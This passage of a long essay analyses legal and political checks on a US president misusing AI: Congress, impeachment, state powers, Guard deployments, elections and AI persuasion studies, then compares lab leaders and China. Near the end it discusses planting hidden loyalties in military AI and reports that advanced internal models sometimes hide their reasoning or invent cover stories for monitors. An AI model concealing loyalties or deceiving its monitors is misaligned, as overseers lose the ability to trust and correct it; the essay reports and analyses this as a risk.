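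The House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212, according to Williams (2026), in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. The Senate's version stalled that month because Democrats blocked it over the administration's handling of the Iran war, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). Their objections were unrelated to AI, but they held up the strictest limits on autonomous weapons that either chamber had drafted. In mid-November the bill was still in dispute, with some Democrats trying to remove a section on weapons technology shared with Israel, according to Ioanes (2026), in *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*. None of the bill's AI limits had become law by then.

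Wider regulation has moved even more slowly. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that Trump and Congress were both resisting the industry's own warnings.

### Impeachment

Impeachment is the only power that removes a president outright. Impeachment by the House works like an indictment and takes a simple majority. The Senate then holds a trial and needs two thirds of the senators present to convict, or 67 if all 100 attend. It has never convicted a president.

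| Trial | Most votes to convict | Votes needed | Guilty votes from the president's party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Johnson, 1868 | 35 | 36 | 0 |
| Bill Clinton, 1999 | 50 | 67 | 0 |
| Donald Trump, 2020 | 48 | 67 | 1 |
| Donald Trump, 2021 | 57 | 67 | 7 |

Conviction requires two thirds of the Senate, which no party has held since the 1960s, so it depends on senators voting against a president of their own party. Their party's primary voters are the most likely to punish them. Ten House Republicans voted to impeach Trump in January 2021 after the attack on the Capitol. Four retired, four lost primaries, and two were still in the House two years later.

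Nixon is the exception. In August 1974 the Supreme Court's ruling on his tapes forced him to release a recording in which he agreed to use the CIA to obstruct the FBI. Republican leaders told him that hardly any senators still supported him, and he resigned before the House could vote on impeachment. His case suggests that party loyalty can break when nobody can explain away the evidence. But his resignation came more than two years after the Watergate burglary, and the evidence existed because he had recorded himself. Logs of a president's instructions to an AI system could be just as damning if Congress could obtain them.

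Senators can also acquit on the assumption that someone else will act. In 2021 the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, blamed Trump for the attack but voted to acquit because Trump had already left office, and noted that former presidents could still be prosecuted. Three years later the Supreme Court gave former presidents immunity for much of what they did in office.

Congress can impeach other officials. In February 2024, a Republican House impeached Biden's homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, by one vote. The Democratic Senate dismissed the charges without a full trial.

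### The Congress that begins in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November 2026 and take control on 3 January 2027. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that they flipped seven Republican seats to reach at least 54 of the Senate's 100, and cites an Associated Press estimate of about 255 of the 435 House seats. The table gives the votes needed if every member takes part.

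| Action | House (Democrats about 255) | Senate (Democrats at least 54) |
|---|---|---|
| Hold hearings and issue subpoenas | Committee majority | Committee majority |
| Reject a president's nominee | No role | 51 |
| Pass an ordinary bill | 218 | 60 to end debate |
| Override a veto | 290 | 67 |
| Impeach and remove a president | 218 | 67 |

Democrats will be able to investigate, block nominees and stop another partisan spending bill like that of July 2025. They could impeach Trump without Republican votes, though they may not want to. In June 2025, 128 House Democrats joined Republicans in setting aside an impeachment resolution against him. Removing him would take the votes of about 13 Republican senators, and overriding a veto would take the same number plus about 35 House Republicans. Senate Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule by a simple majority, but Trump could still veto whatever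 they passed.

Democrats' best chance of limiting executive AI by law is to attach the limits to bills that Trump needs, such as the annual defence bill, government funding or a renewal of the Defense Production Act. He could refuse to sign and blame them for any shutdown that follows. The outgoing Republican Congress may also settle some of these bills in December, before the new members arrive.

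Congressional committees can subpoena AI companies as well as officials without Trump's approval, and companies have usually complied faster than the White House. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could have to explain which unreleased models the administration has rejected and what research the National Security Agency asked them to stop. Classification rules would limit some of their answers to closed sessions.

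## State governments as a counterweight

States can refuse to help a president, just as Congress can refuse to provide money. They run elections and have their own police, courts, prosecutors, laws and records. A president can't dismiss a governor or a sheriff. State and local police forces had nearly 800,000 sworn officers in 2018, compared with about 137,000 federal officers who could make arrests around the same time.

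### What Washington can't make states do

Federal officials can't order state officials to carry out federal law. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for two sheriffs who had challenged a law that made local police run background checks on handgun buyers. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that federal power would grow "immeasurably" if Washington could use the police of fifty states at no cost to itself. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court applied this rule against "commandeering" to a law that forbade states to legalise sports betting, holding that Congress can't tell state legislatures which laws to pass or not to pass.

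A president who used AI to list half a million people who had overstayed their visas would still need officers to arrest them, and a sheriff could refuse to provide any. Many sheriffs would volunteer, though. By the end of 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement had more than a thousand agreements under which state and local officers help it. The right to refuse therefore protects people most where state and local leaders oppose the president. AI could weaken the protection even there, because software that finds people, or drones that follow them, could do some of the work that sheriffs refuse.

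States also hold records that federal agencies want. In 2025 the Agriculture Department told states to hand over personal data on people who receive food stamps and threatened to withhold money from those that refused. About twenty states sued, and that October a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the demand for those states. States have less control over data that their contractors hold. In August 2025 Illinois officials found that Flock, which runs licence plate cameras for local police, had given federal border officers access to Illinois data in breach of state law.

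### What state lawyers can reach

State attorneys general have become the administration's most persistent opponents in court. The Colorado Attorney General's *Defending Colorado* reports that the state filed or joined 80 lawsuits between January 2025 and early September 2026. States can often show the concrete injury required to sue, such as a lost grant, and they can afford a long case.

State prosecutors can also charge an aide or contractor whom the president has pardoned, but they need evidence. After an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis in January 2026, Minnesota's investigators said the FBI had cut off their access to the case materials. If a president's aides used an AI agent to hack a rival, the logs would probably be on federal servers, and a state court generally can't make federal officials produce them.

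No state controls a frontier model, a classified programme or the armed forces, but states have some power over the labs. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California let OpenAI restructure after it made several commitments, including that a safety committee could halt a model's release. A year later eight attorneys general sued OpenAI. They accuse it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing, according to *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). Lawsuits like these might make a lab hesitate to break state law as a favour to a president.

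### The fight over state AI laws

The rule against commandeering does little to protect state AI laws, because Congress may override state law when it regulates private companies, as *Murphy* also confirmed. A president can't preempt state law in this way by executive order, so opponents of state AI laws went to Congress first.

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing almost any state law that regulates AI, as part of its tax and spending bill. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* describes how supporters in the Senate cut the ban to five years, renamed it a "temporary pause" and tied it to broadband funding. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The Institute thinks Congress should ideally be the main regulator of frontier AI, but objects that the ban would have blocked state laws without replacing them. Washington and the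 states divided up the regulation of electricity over decades, as people learned what the technology did.

Two large states then regulated frontier AI themselves. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who report dangers. New York's legislature had passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in December. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

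Eight days before Hochul signed, Trump had tried to discourage such laws with *Executive Order 14365* (2025). He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones and deny those states part of their broadband money. He also told other agencies to consider giving grants only to states that agreed not to enforce such laws. The attorney general created the task force on 9 January 2026.

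On 20 March the White House sent Congress a framework for a national standard. Ko and Stroud (2026), in *How the Executive Branch Is Reshaping AI Federalism*, note that the framework contained no funding threats and promised to respect the states' traditional powers over matters such as fraud and child safety. But the December order stayed in force. They call the result "managed federalism", in which states formally keep their powers but hesitate to use them. In Utah, a bill to regulate AI developers won unanimous support in committee but failed after federal officials and industry opposed it. An Arizona proposal to label misleading AI-generated media also stalled after the order.

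The courts might stop the government from using money this way. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Supreme Court held that Congress couldn't threaten to take away a state's existing Medicaid money, more than a tenth of its budget, to make it expand the programme. But the broadband money is a much smaller sum. Ko and Stroud mainly argue that the pressure affects legislators before there is anything for a judge to review.

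Ko and Stroud's evidence is two stalled bills, including an Arizona bill they had helped to develop. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before, and that the White House had shown no sign of withholding money from anyone. Illinois legislators had just voted almost unanimously to add independent audits to the kind of rules that California and New York have. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law although the trade association CCIA asked him to veto it. Ko and Stroud would answer that counting bills doesn't reveal which ones legislators weakened or never wrote, which is a fair point but hard to test.

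In April Elon Musk's xAI sued over a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", and the Justice Department joined the case in support of the company. The department argued that the law itself compelled discrimination by race and sex (Barnes & Thornburg, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, 2026). By July Colorado had repealed the law (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). Federal pressure may have contributed to the repeal, but the governor had wanted changes since he signed the law in 2024.

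xAI did worse in Minnesota, which had banned AI tools that make fake nude images of people. The Justice Department supported the company there too, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported. On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend the ban. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that she or he did so mainly because the company had waited nearly three months to sue, and didn't decide whether the ban violated free speech. xAI has appealed.

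Congress has moved towards the states' position on AI regulation. In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a bill that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The version they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, would have stopped states from adding new duties for developers on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan announced a change to "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one. Industry would still face different rules in different states. CCIA estimates that full preemption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, mostly through tax revenue from faster growth, but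 the estimate depends on its assumptions about how quickly companies would adopt AI.

### Do these laws restrain a president?

All of these frontier laws regulate companies, and California's SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from the catastrophic risks it covers. A state couldn't regulate federal agencies directly anyway. In 1920 the Supreme Court held that Maryland couldn't punish a postal worker for driving a mail truck without a state licence, and a state law on how the Pentagon may use AI would fail for the same reason.

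The laws could still help by making information public. The federal centre that tests AI models has stopped publishing its findings, but SB 53 makes labs publish some of their own and send incident reports to officials who don't work for the president. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but generally only if the danger they report threatens more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An engineer who found that colleagues were making a model secretly loyal to one politician might struggle to show a danger that large. A state could pass a law against hidden loyalties, and such a law would probably survive floor preemption.

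### Troops and the National Guard

Governors command the National Guard, a force of about 430,000 mostly part-time soldiers, until a president calls its members into federal service. In June 2025 Trump took control of about 4,000 members of California's Guard during protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, and also sent 700 Marines. No president had taken over a state's Guard against its governor's wishes since 1965, when Lyndon Johnson did so to protect civil rights marchers in Alabama. That autumn Trump also took control of Guard members in Oregon and Illinois over their governors' objections, and sent members of the Texas Guard to Chicago. Other governors, such as Tennessee's, agreed to deployments in their states.

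Trump relied on a 1908 law that lets a president call up the National Guard when he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". In *Trump v. Illinois*, decided on 23 December 2025, the Supreme Court majority concluded that "regular forces" probably means the regular military, not immigration officers. On that reading, a president can call up the Guard this way only where soldiers may legally enforce the law and he still can't enforce it with their help. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 usually forbids soldiers to enforce the law. The government claimed a constitutional power to protect federal staff and buildings, but also argued that this protection doesn't count as executing the laws. The majority replied that the 1908 law then couldn't apply, because it covers only executing the laws.

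The vote was six to three, with Justice Kavanaugh agreeing on narrower grounds. According to Just Security's *Trump v. Illinois*, Trump then withdrew the federalised troops from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland but promised to return, "perhaps in a much different and stronger form". On 23 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled 2–1, with a Trump appointee in the majority, that the Los Angeles deployment was probably illegal too. Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, stresses that the judges gave the president only limited deference and interpreted "rebellion" narrowly. The ruling came sixteen months after the troops arrived and long after they had left.

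Washington, D.C., has no governor, and the president always commands its Guard. Troops began patrolling the city in August 2025, and in October 2026 an appeals court was still considering whether the deployment was legal, according to Scripps News' *Appeals court presses Trump administration on legality of DC National Guard deployment* (2026).

A president still has other legal grounds for sending troops into a state, mainly the Insurrection Act, whose oldest parts date from the 1790s.

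| Legal basis | When a president may use it | Does the state have to ask? |
|---|---|---|
| 1908 law, third condition | He can't execute federal law with the regular military | No |
| Insurrection Act, section 251 | An insurrection against a state's government | Yes |
| Insurrection Act, section 252 | Obstruction or rebellion makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts | No |
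| Insurrection Act, section 253 | Violence or conspiracy deprives people of rights that the state doesn't protect, or obstructs federal law | No |
| Claimed constitutional power | A threat to federal staff, property or functions | No |

Sections 252 and 253 of the Insurrection Act are the most worrying for anyone who relies on governors as a counterweight. Their wording is broad, and in 1827 the Supreme Court held that the president alone decides whether an emergency justifies calling out the militia. Later courts have been more willing to review such decisions, but in *Trump v. Illinois* the justices expressly left open how far they may do so. Trump threatened to use the act in Minneapolis in January 2026 and said a day later that he saw no reason to do so yet.

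Kavanaugh warned that the ruling could lead presidents to use regular soldiers more often than the Guard. Just Security responds that this would be awkward for the administration, which told the Court that regular soldiers are trained to destroy an enemy and that using them in Chicago would significantly impede immigration enforcement.

A governor could therefore lose command of the Guard in the crisis when it mattered most. Federal law leaves only the separate state defence forces under a governor's permanent control, and they are small, largely volunteer bodies in fewer than half the states. State forces still make a coup harder by adding armed units that plotters would have to win over, though no state has forces that could match military robots.

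### States can misuse AI too

States have already harmed people with automated systems. Between 2013 and 2015 Michigan's unemployment agency let software decide who had committed fraud, and the agency seized wages and tax refunds from some of the people it accused. A state review of about 22,000 of the automated findings later concluded that 93 per cent were wrong. In May 2025 a Texas sheriff's officer searched more than 80,000 licence plate cameras across the country, including some in states where abortion is legal, for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said he was worried about her safety.

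Governors can also concentrate power. In the 1930s Huey Long controlled Louisiana's legislature and much of its courts and local government, even after he left the governorship for the US Senate. Federal prosecutors sent several leaders of his faction to prison after his death. The Insurrection Act has also protected people from their own states. In 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower used it to take control of the Arkansas National Guard from Governor Orval Faubus, who had used the Guard to keep Black students out of a Little Rock school. Weakening the act to restrain a president would also weaken that protection.

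A governor who used AI to dominate a state would do serious harm, but he would still face federal judges, Congress and the Justice Department, and residents could move away. The president could also take control of any army the governor had.

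## Elections, term limits and the transfer of power

Elections and term limits can remove a president, so many people doubt that any president could use AI to entrench himself. A president can win only two elections, the states count the votes, and every president who lost has left office. If that continues, even a president who badly misused AI would not keep power long enough for it to count as severe power concentration. This argument works only if the term limit holds, officials count votes honestly, a losing president leaves, voters can still judge for themselves, and the next election comes soon enough to matter.

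### The two-term limit

The states ratified the Twenty-second Amendment in 1951, after Franklin Roosevelt had won four elections. It begins, "No person shall be elected to the office of the President more than twice". Someone who has served more than two years of another president's term can be elected president only once.

The supposed loopholes in the two-term limit depend on the word "elected". In a 1999 law review article, Bruce Peabody and Scott Gant argued that a twice-elected president could still return to office by succession, for example by becoming vice president and taking over when the president resigned. The Twelfth Amendment bars anyone "constitutionally ineligible" for the presidency from becoming vice president, but people disagree about whether that phrase covers the term limit, and no court has had to decide. The same doubt applies to a former president who became Speaker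 of the House, who is next in line after the vice president. Either plan needs a stand-in to win the presidency and then give it up, and nobody could legally force the stand-in to resign.

Trump told NBC in March 2025 that he was "not joking" about a third term. That October he called the idea of returning to office through the vice presidency "too cute" and said it was pretty clear that he wasn't allowed to run. Andy Ogles, a Republican congressman, had proposed a constitutional amendment allowing a third term only for presidents whose first two weren't consecutive, which would have included Trump but not Barack Obama. The amendment would need the approval of two thirds of both chambers of Congress and 38 states.

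A president could not legally stay in office by cancelling the election. Congress sets the date, and the Twentieth Amendment ends the president's term at noon on 20 January whether or not anybody has won. The country voted on schedule in 1864 and 1944, during its largest wars.

A term limit removes a leader but not necessarily the ruling group. Vladimir Putin obeyed Russia's limit on consecutive terms in 2008 by becoming prime minister under an ally, Dmitry Medvedev, and returned as president four years later. The prospect of losing re-election also cannot deter a second-term US president.

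### Thousands of election offices

The Constitution lets state legislatures set the rules for congressional elections, lets Congress override them, and gives the president no role in either. States also decide how to choose their presidential electors. Around 10,000 counties, cities and towns run the elections, with staff the president can't fire. Nearly all voters now use paper ballots, so officials can check a hacked machine's count by recounting the ballots.

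A president who wanted to steal an election wouldn't need to control all of those offices. In 2020 Joe Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by fewer than 43,000 votes combined. If Trump had won all three, the Electoral College would have tied and the House would have chosen the president, with each state's delegation casting one vote. Decentralisation makes nationwide fraud very hard, but it gives much less protection when the result depends on a few counties.

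States can also tilt elections on a president's behalf. The Associated Press article *Trump's fixation on voting has had mixed results* (2026) reports that Republican-run states redrew their congressional districts as Trump had demanded. California's Democrats responded with their own new map.

### November 2020 to January 2021

Trump refused to accept his defeat in 2020. He and his allies filed about sixty lawsuits and lost almost all of them, some before judges he had appointed. On 2 January 2021 he phoned Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's Republican secretary of state, and asked him to "find" 11,780 votes, one more than Biden's margin. Raffensperger refused. In seven states, Republicans signed certificates falsely presenting themselves as the chosen electors, but no governor endorsed the certificates.

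Jeffrey Clark, a Justice Department official, wanted to send Georgia a letter falsely claiming that the department had found significant problems with the vote. On 3 January Trump considered making him acting attorney general, but dropped the idea after other senior officials said they would resign. Vice President Mike Pence presided over the count on 6 January and refused to reject or delay electoral votes. A crowd of Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol and interrupted the count for hours. After Congress reconvened that night, 147 Republicans voted to reject at least one state's results, but they were a minority, and Biden took office on schedule.

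Raffensperger, the judges and Pence could all defy Trump because he had no power to dismiss them, and AI wouldn't change that. The Justice Department officials were in a weaker position, since their only leverage was that the president needed them. On the podcast AXRP, Davidson argued that leaders who dismantle democracies have so far needed justifications their supporters could rally behind, and that AI systems carrying out a leader's instructions would have far fewer qualms. A president with capable AI lawyers would lose less if his staff walked out, but he would still need someone to sign the letter to Georgia, and the state's officials could still ignore it.

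In December 2022 Biden signed the Electoral Count Reform Act, which replaced a confusing law of 1887. The vice president's role in the count is now expressly ministerial. An objection to a state's votes needs the support of a fifth of each chamber instead of one member of each, and the act narrows the permitted grounds. Candidates can take a dispute over a state's certificate to a special panel of three federal judges, who must act quickly. State legislatures can no longer claim that an election "failed" and choose the electors themselves. In January 2025 Vice President Kamala Harris presided over the count of the election she had lost, and nobody objected.

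But majorities in both chambers could still throw out a state's valid votes in bad faith, and it isn't clear that a court would stop them. The act also covers only presidential elections.

Immunity for official acts may embolden a president who wants to interfere with an election, but it may also remove one reason to cling to office, the fear of prison.

### Presidential orders and voter rolls since 2025

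Presidents of both parties have tried to influence how elections are run. In 2021 Biden ordered federal agencies to help people register to vote. Republican officials attacked the order as partisan, and Trump revoked it when he returned to office. Trump's own orders went much further, because they tried to change the rules that states apply.

| Federal effort | Aim | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
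| March 2025 order | Require documents proving citizenship on the federal registration form, and penalise states that count late-arriving mail ballots | Judges permanently blocked key parts |
| March 2026 order | Compile federal lists of eligible citizens and restrict delivery of mail ballots | Supreme Court kept the postal rule on hold for the midterms |
| Demands for full voter files | Check state rolls against immigration data and press states to remove people | Judge struck down the programme in October 2026 |
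| Expanded SAVE database | Let states check voters' citizenship in bulk | Supreme Court allowed it for now |

In April 2025 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly blocked the citizenship requirement, holding that the Constitution gives Congress and the states, not the president, authority over federal elections. The Washington Times (2025) reported that she thought it "premature" to rule on the penalties over late ballots. Von Spakovsky (2025), who supports the order, stressed in *Court Upholds Majority of Trump’s Executive Order on Election Integrity* that she had blocked only two of the five challenged parts. The administration did worse as the cases went on. *Attorney General Ellison wins court order striking down Trump executive order* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that a coalition of attorneys general won a permanent block on key provisions in June 2026, including those on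 late ballots.

The second order threatened voters more directly. It instructed the Postal Service to deliver ballots only to people whom states had identified as eligible. When a senator asked Postmaster General David Steiner whether his staff would deliver ballots in a state that didn't comply, he answered, "Under our proposed regulation, no," according to Ballotpedia.

The Supreme Court first ruled in August that lower courts had blocked the order too early. A judge then blocked it again, and on 14 September the Court left the postal rule on hold. Roll Call's *Supreme Court blocks efforts to stop mail voting this fall* (2026) notes that Justice Kavanaugh thought the rule might be lawful, but that states had no time to apply it before November. Justices Alito and Thomas would have let the rule proceed. A president who issued such a rule early enough might win Kavanaugh's vote, though the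 majority thought the government was unlikely to succeed on the merits.

The Justice Department also demanded states' full voter files, including dates of birth and partial Social Security numbers. Some Republican secretaries of state refused along with Democratic ones. Rivas (2026), in *With nothing but losses*, found that the department had not persuaded any court by August. In October a judge struck down the department's whole plan to check the rolls and press states to remove people from them, according to CBS News' *Judge strikes down DOJ's policy of reviewing state voter rolls* (2026). The ruling also covers files states had handed over willingly, according to Rivas (2026) in *Federal judge shuts down Trump DOJ's nationwide voter roll crusade*.

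States may still run their own checks through SAVE, a Homeland Security database built to keep noncitizens from claiming benefits. A judge found the expanded version illegal in June, but on 25 September the Supreme Court put her ruling on hold. PBS News' *Supreme Court lets Trump administration use revamped federal voter eligibility database* (2026) reports that at least 67 million registrations had been checked through the system. Officials in Travis County, Texas, investigated 97 voters it had flagged as apparent noncitizens and found that at least 10 per cent, and probably up to 21 per cent, were citizens. Federal law stops most states from removing voters in bulk within 90 days of an election, so the September order came too late to have much effect on the November election. The Supreme Court will soon decide whether the 90-day limit applies to suspected noncitizens, according to News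 From The States' *US Supreme Court to weigh last-minute purges of suspected noncitizen voters* (2026).

Better AI could make such checks more accurate, but it could also produce thousands of plausible challenges to voters' eligibility in one county a week before the vote, far more than a small election office could investigate. The 90-day limit would protect against that better than any test of the software.

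### How well AI persuades voters

A president could influence voters without interfering with the voting system. Rozenshtein describes government mass messaging as one mechanism, and thinks it would undermine the other checks, because people can't organise against an abuse they never hear about.

Two large studies published in December 2025 tested how far AI can shift political opinions. One of them, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt et al., Science, 2025), reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with one of 19 language models that argued for one side. Across 707 issues, the most persuasive set-up shifted opinions by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who were initially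 opposed.

Conversations with two leading models were 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. About a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to one of them, GPT-4o, remained. Further training for persuasion increased a model's effect by up to 51 per cent and better instructions by up to 27 per cent, but tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a percentage point. That counts against Rozenshtein's scenario, in which an Ohio parent and her neighbour each receive a message designed for them. The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the more persuasive ones made more false claims.

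Opinions about candidates are harder to move. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025), Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues had nearly 6,000 people in three countries talk to a model that supported one of the two main candidates in a national election. Among 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election, a model arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and a model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points. The 3.9-point shift towards Harris was roughly four times the effect of typical video advertisements in 2016 and 2020.

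*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two survey experiments with 10,417 people, in which chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. The estimated cost per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting voters to pay attention, was $48 to $74 for chatbots and $100 for ordinary campaign methods. The researchers thought the ordinary methods were still much easier to scale up.

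The participants in all these experiments had agreed to take part. Outside an experiment, a voter who dislikes the president can close the chat window, and an opponent can run a chatbot too. Few experiments can measure how voters are affected by talking every day, for years, to an assistant whose maker is under pressure from the White House. A small bias in a product with a billion users might matter more than any campaign, and users would have little reason to notice it.

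### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns were already using AI-made videos a year before the midterms. In October 2025 the Republicans' Senate campaign committee posted a deepfake of Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, saying something about the government shutdown that he had really said to a reporter. A small label identified the video as AI-generated.

Nobody appears to have measured any effect of AI-made advertisements on votes in the midterms. Earlier research gives reason for caution about large effects. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns and estimated that contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom people voted for in general elections.

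The administration's conduct worried election officials more than deepfakes did. *Voting Experts Feared “Chaos” on Election Day. So Far, It Hasn't Materialized* (Fifield and Elkind, 2026) describes threats to prosecute officials, send agents to polling places and seize voting machines. The threats did not lead to a confrontation on 3 November. *After months of anxiety over Trump administration’s tactics, voting runs smoothly* (Huseman, 2026) lists ordinary problems, such as floods that closed a few polling places and a programming error that disrupted the count in Westchester County, New York.

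On the night of the 2026 midterms, Trump said he would accept the results and was prepared to work with Democrats, according to The New York Times' *Trump says he will accept results of US midterm elections* (2026). By the end of the night, no major national or statewide Republican had disputed the results. Trump had spent two years trying to change the rules, and he accepted the outcome after losing in court and at the polls. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the claim that American checks have already failed.

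The 2026 midterms didn't test what would happen after a narrow defeat. Exit polls put Trump's approval at 38 per cent, and Democrats won seats in states as Republican as Kansas and South Carolina. *Election officials prepared for the worst. Trump's midterm threats never fully materialized* (Huseman, 2026) reports that officials still don't know whether their preparations deterred federal intervention. *Lessons From the 2026 Midterms* (Voting Rights Lab, 2026) warns that wide margins hid weaknesses in state law that a closer race could have exposed. Trump also wasn't on the ballot, and losing Congress matters far less to a president than losing the presidency.

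*Democrats dominated elections for the offices that will oversee the 2028 election* (Rakich, 2026) reports that Democrats took control of the top election office in at least five more states. That makes it harder for a Republican president to pressure state officials in 2028, and easier for a later Democratic president to do so.

### Whether the next election comes in time

Some forecasters expect very capable AI before the presidential election on 7 November 2028. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues imagined AI overtaking the best human AI researchers during 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. If AI develops that fast, the 2026 midterms were the last federal election before superintelligence.

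Before a president could use such AI to control the country, he would have to get it into the agencies and the armed forces, past the delays that slow government purchases. How long that takes matters as much as when the AI arrives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI is equally likely to arrive at any time and that a president would then need six months to make himself impossible to remove. Federal elections are two years apart, so the chance that one would fall within those six months is one in four, and for a presidential election it is one in eight. If he needed two years, voters would get at least one chance to respond, and if he needed four, they could replace him.

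An election inside that period would help only if the loser left. The ten weeks between a presidential election and the inauguration would be the most dangerous time, because a defeated president would still command the executive branch and have little left to lose. Venezuela's government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner in 2024 although the opposition published tallies from most polling stations showing he had lost badly, and the security forces kept him in power. In Poland, by contrast, the Law and Justice party lost its majority in 2023 after eight years of weakening the courts, and it left office within two months.

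Elections matter even if AI arrives too fast for voters to react, because they decide who is president when it arrives. The winner in 2028 will serve until January 2033. If AI arrives in the late 2030s, voters will have chosen a president at least twice more, and each party will have had reason to limit powers that the other might soon inherit.

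## Whether company leaders or foreign governments are the greater risk

Voters can't choose or remove the head of an AI lab or the leader of China's Communist Party. If either is more dangerous than a US president, the executive branch is a serious risk but not the foremost one. The table compares the three on what an actor would need to take and keep power with AI.

| | US executive | Leaders of AI labs | China's leadership |
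|---|---|---|---|
| Best models | Has to buy, compel or persuade | Have them first | Has models some months behind, and far fewer chips |
| Armed force | Strongest military in the world | None | Largest military in the world |
| Legal authority | Broad, within statutes and the Constitution | Over their own staff and products | Almost unlimited at home |
| Restraints | Courts, Congress, states, elections | Prosecutors, rivals, staff | Rivals in the party, and the people who carry out orders |
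| Acting unseen | Can classify, but officials leak | Can keep research private, but staff leak | Controls the press and the courts |

Lab leaders have no soldiers, China's leadership is short of computing power, and a US president faces the most restraints. Which of them poses the greatest risk depends largely on which of these serious weaknesses would be easiest to overcome.

### Lab leaders and their missing army

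The chief executive of an AI lab can use its best model without asking anyone. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people who say that both labs have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. People inside the labs are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Keeping models internal might prevent some misuse, but a newspaper or a government auditor could then no longer buy anything close to what the lab's leaders use.

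Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) had warned about this a year earlier in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. They argue that a lab could use its best models to automate its own research, pull far ahead of its rivals and release less to the public, gaining power without anyone outside noticing. They found almost no governance of how labs use their models internally, although most of the laws and bills they reviewed could arguably cover it. California's SB 53, signed later in 2025, requires the largest developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

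Employees have been the most effective check on a lab's leaders. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. They could have used the same threat to force him out, because the company couldn't function without them. A lab whose AI does most of the research will depend on its staff much less.

To gain control of an army, a lab leader would probably have to hide a loyalty in the AI that the military buys. In his AXRP interview, Davidson described several ways this could fail. Somebody might discover the loyalty five years later by running a better test on a stored copy of the model, or by finding the training records. Armies are also likely to use hundreds of specialised systems, so the lab's model would have to secretly insert its loyalty into equipment that other people design and check. He thinks the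 staff best placed to insert a hidden loyalty are those who run the last stage of training, which shapes a model's personality and goals, so the threat from a lab isn't limited to its chief executive.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested another deterrent: a lab that had taught a model to hide its loyalties would have to wonder what the model was hiding from the lab. Davidson replied that the lab could keep back some tests that it hadn't trained the model to pass. Mills's reporting makes that reply less convincing, because researchers say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them. Giving such a model an army would be reckless, but people seeking power have sometimes taken reckless risks. Mills's article also shows that labs leak, since two dozen people talked to a reporter about models that the public wasn't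 supposed to know much about.

### China's leaders and their missing chips

China's legislature abolished the presidency's two-term limit in 2018 by 2,958 votes to 2. The courts answer to the party, and in 2017 the chief justice publicly rejected judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea. Chinese companies can't easily resist their government as Anthropic resisted the Pentagon. In November 2020, regulators halted a record share sale by the payments company Ant Group, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them.

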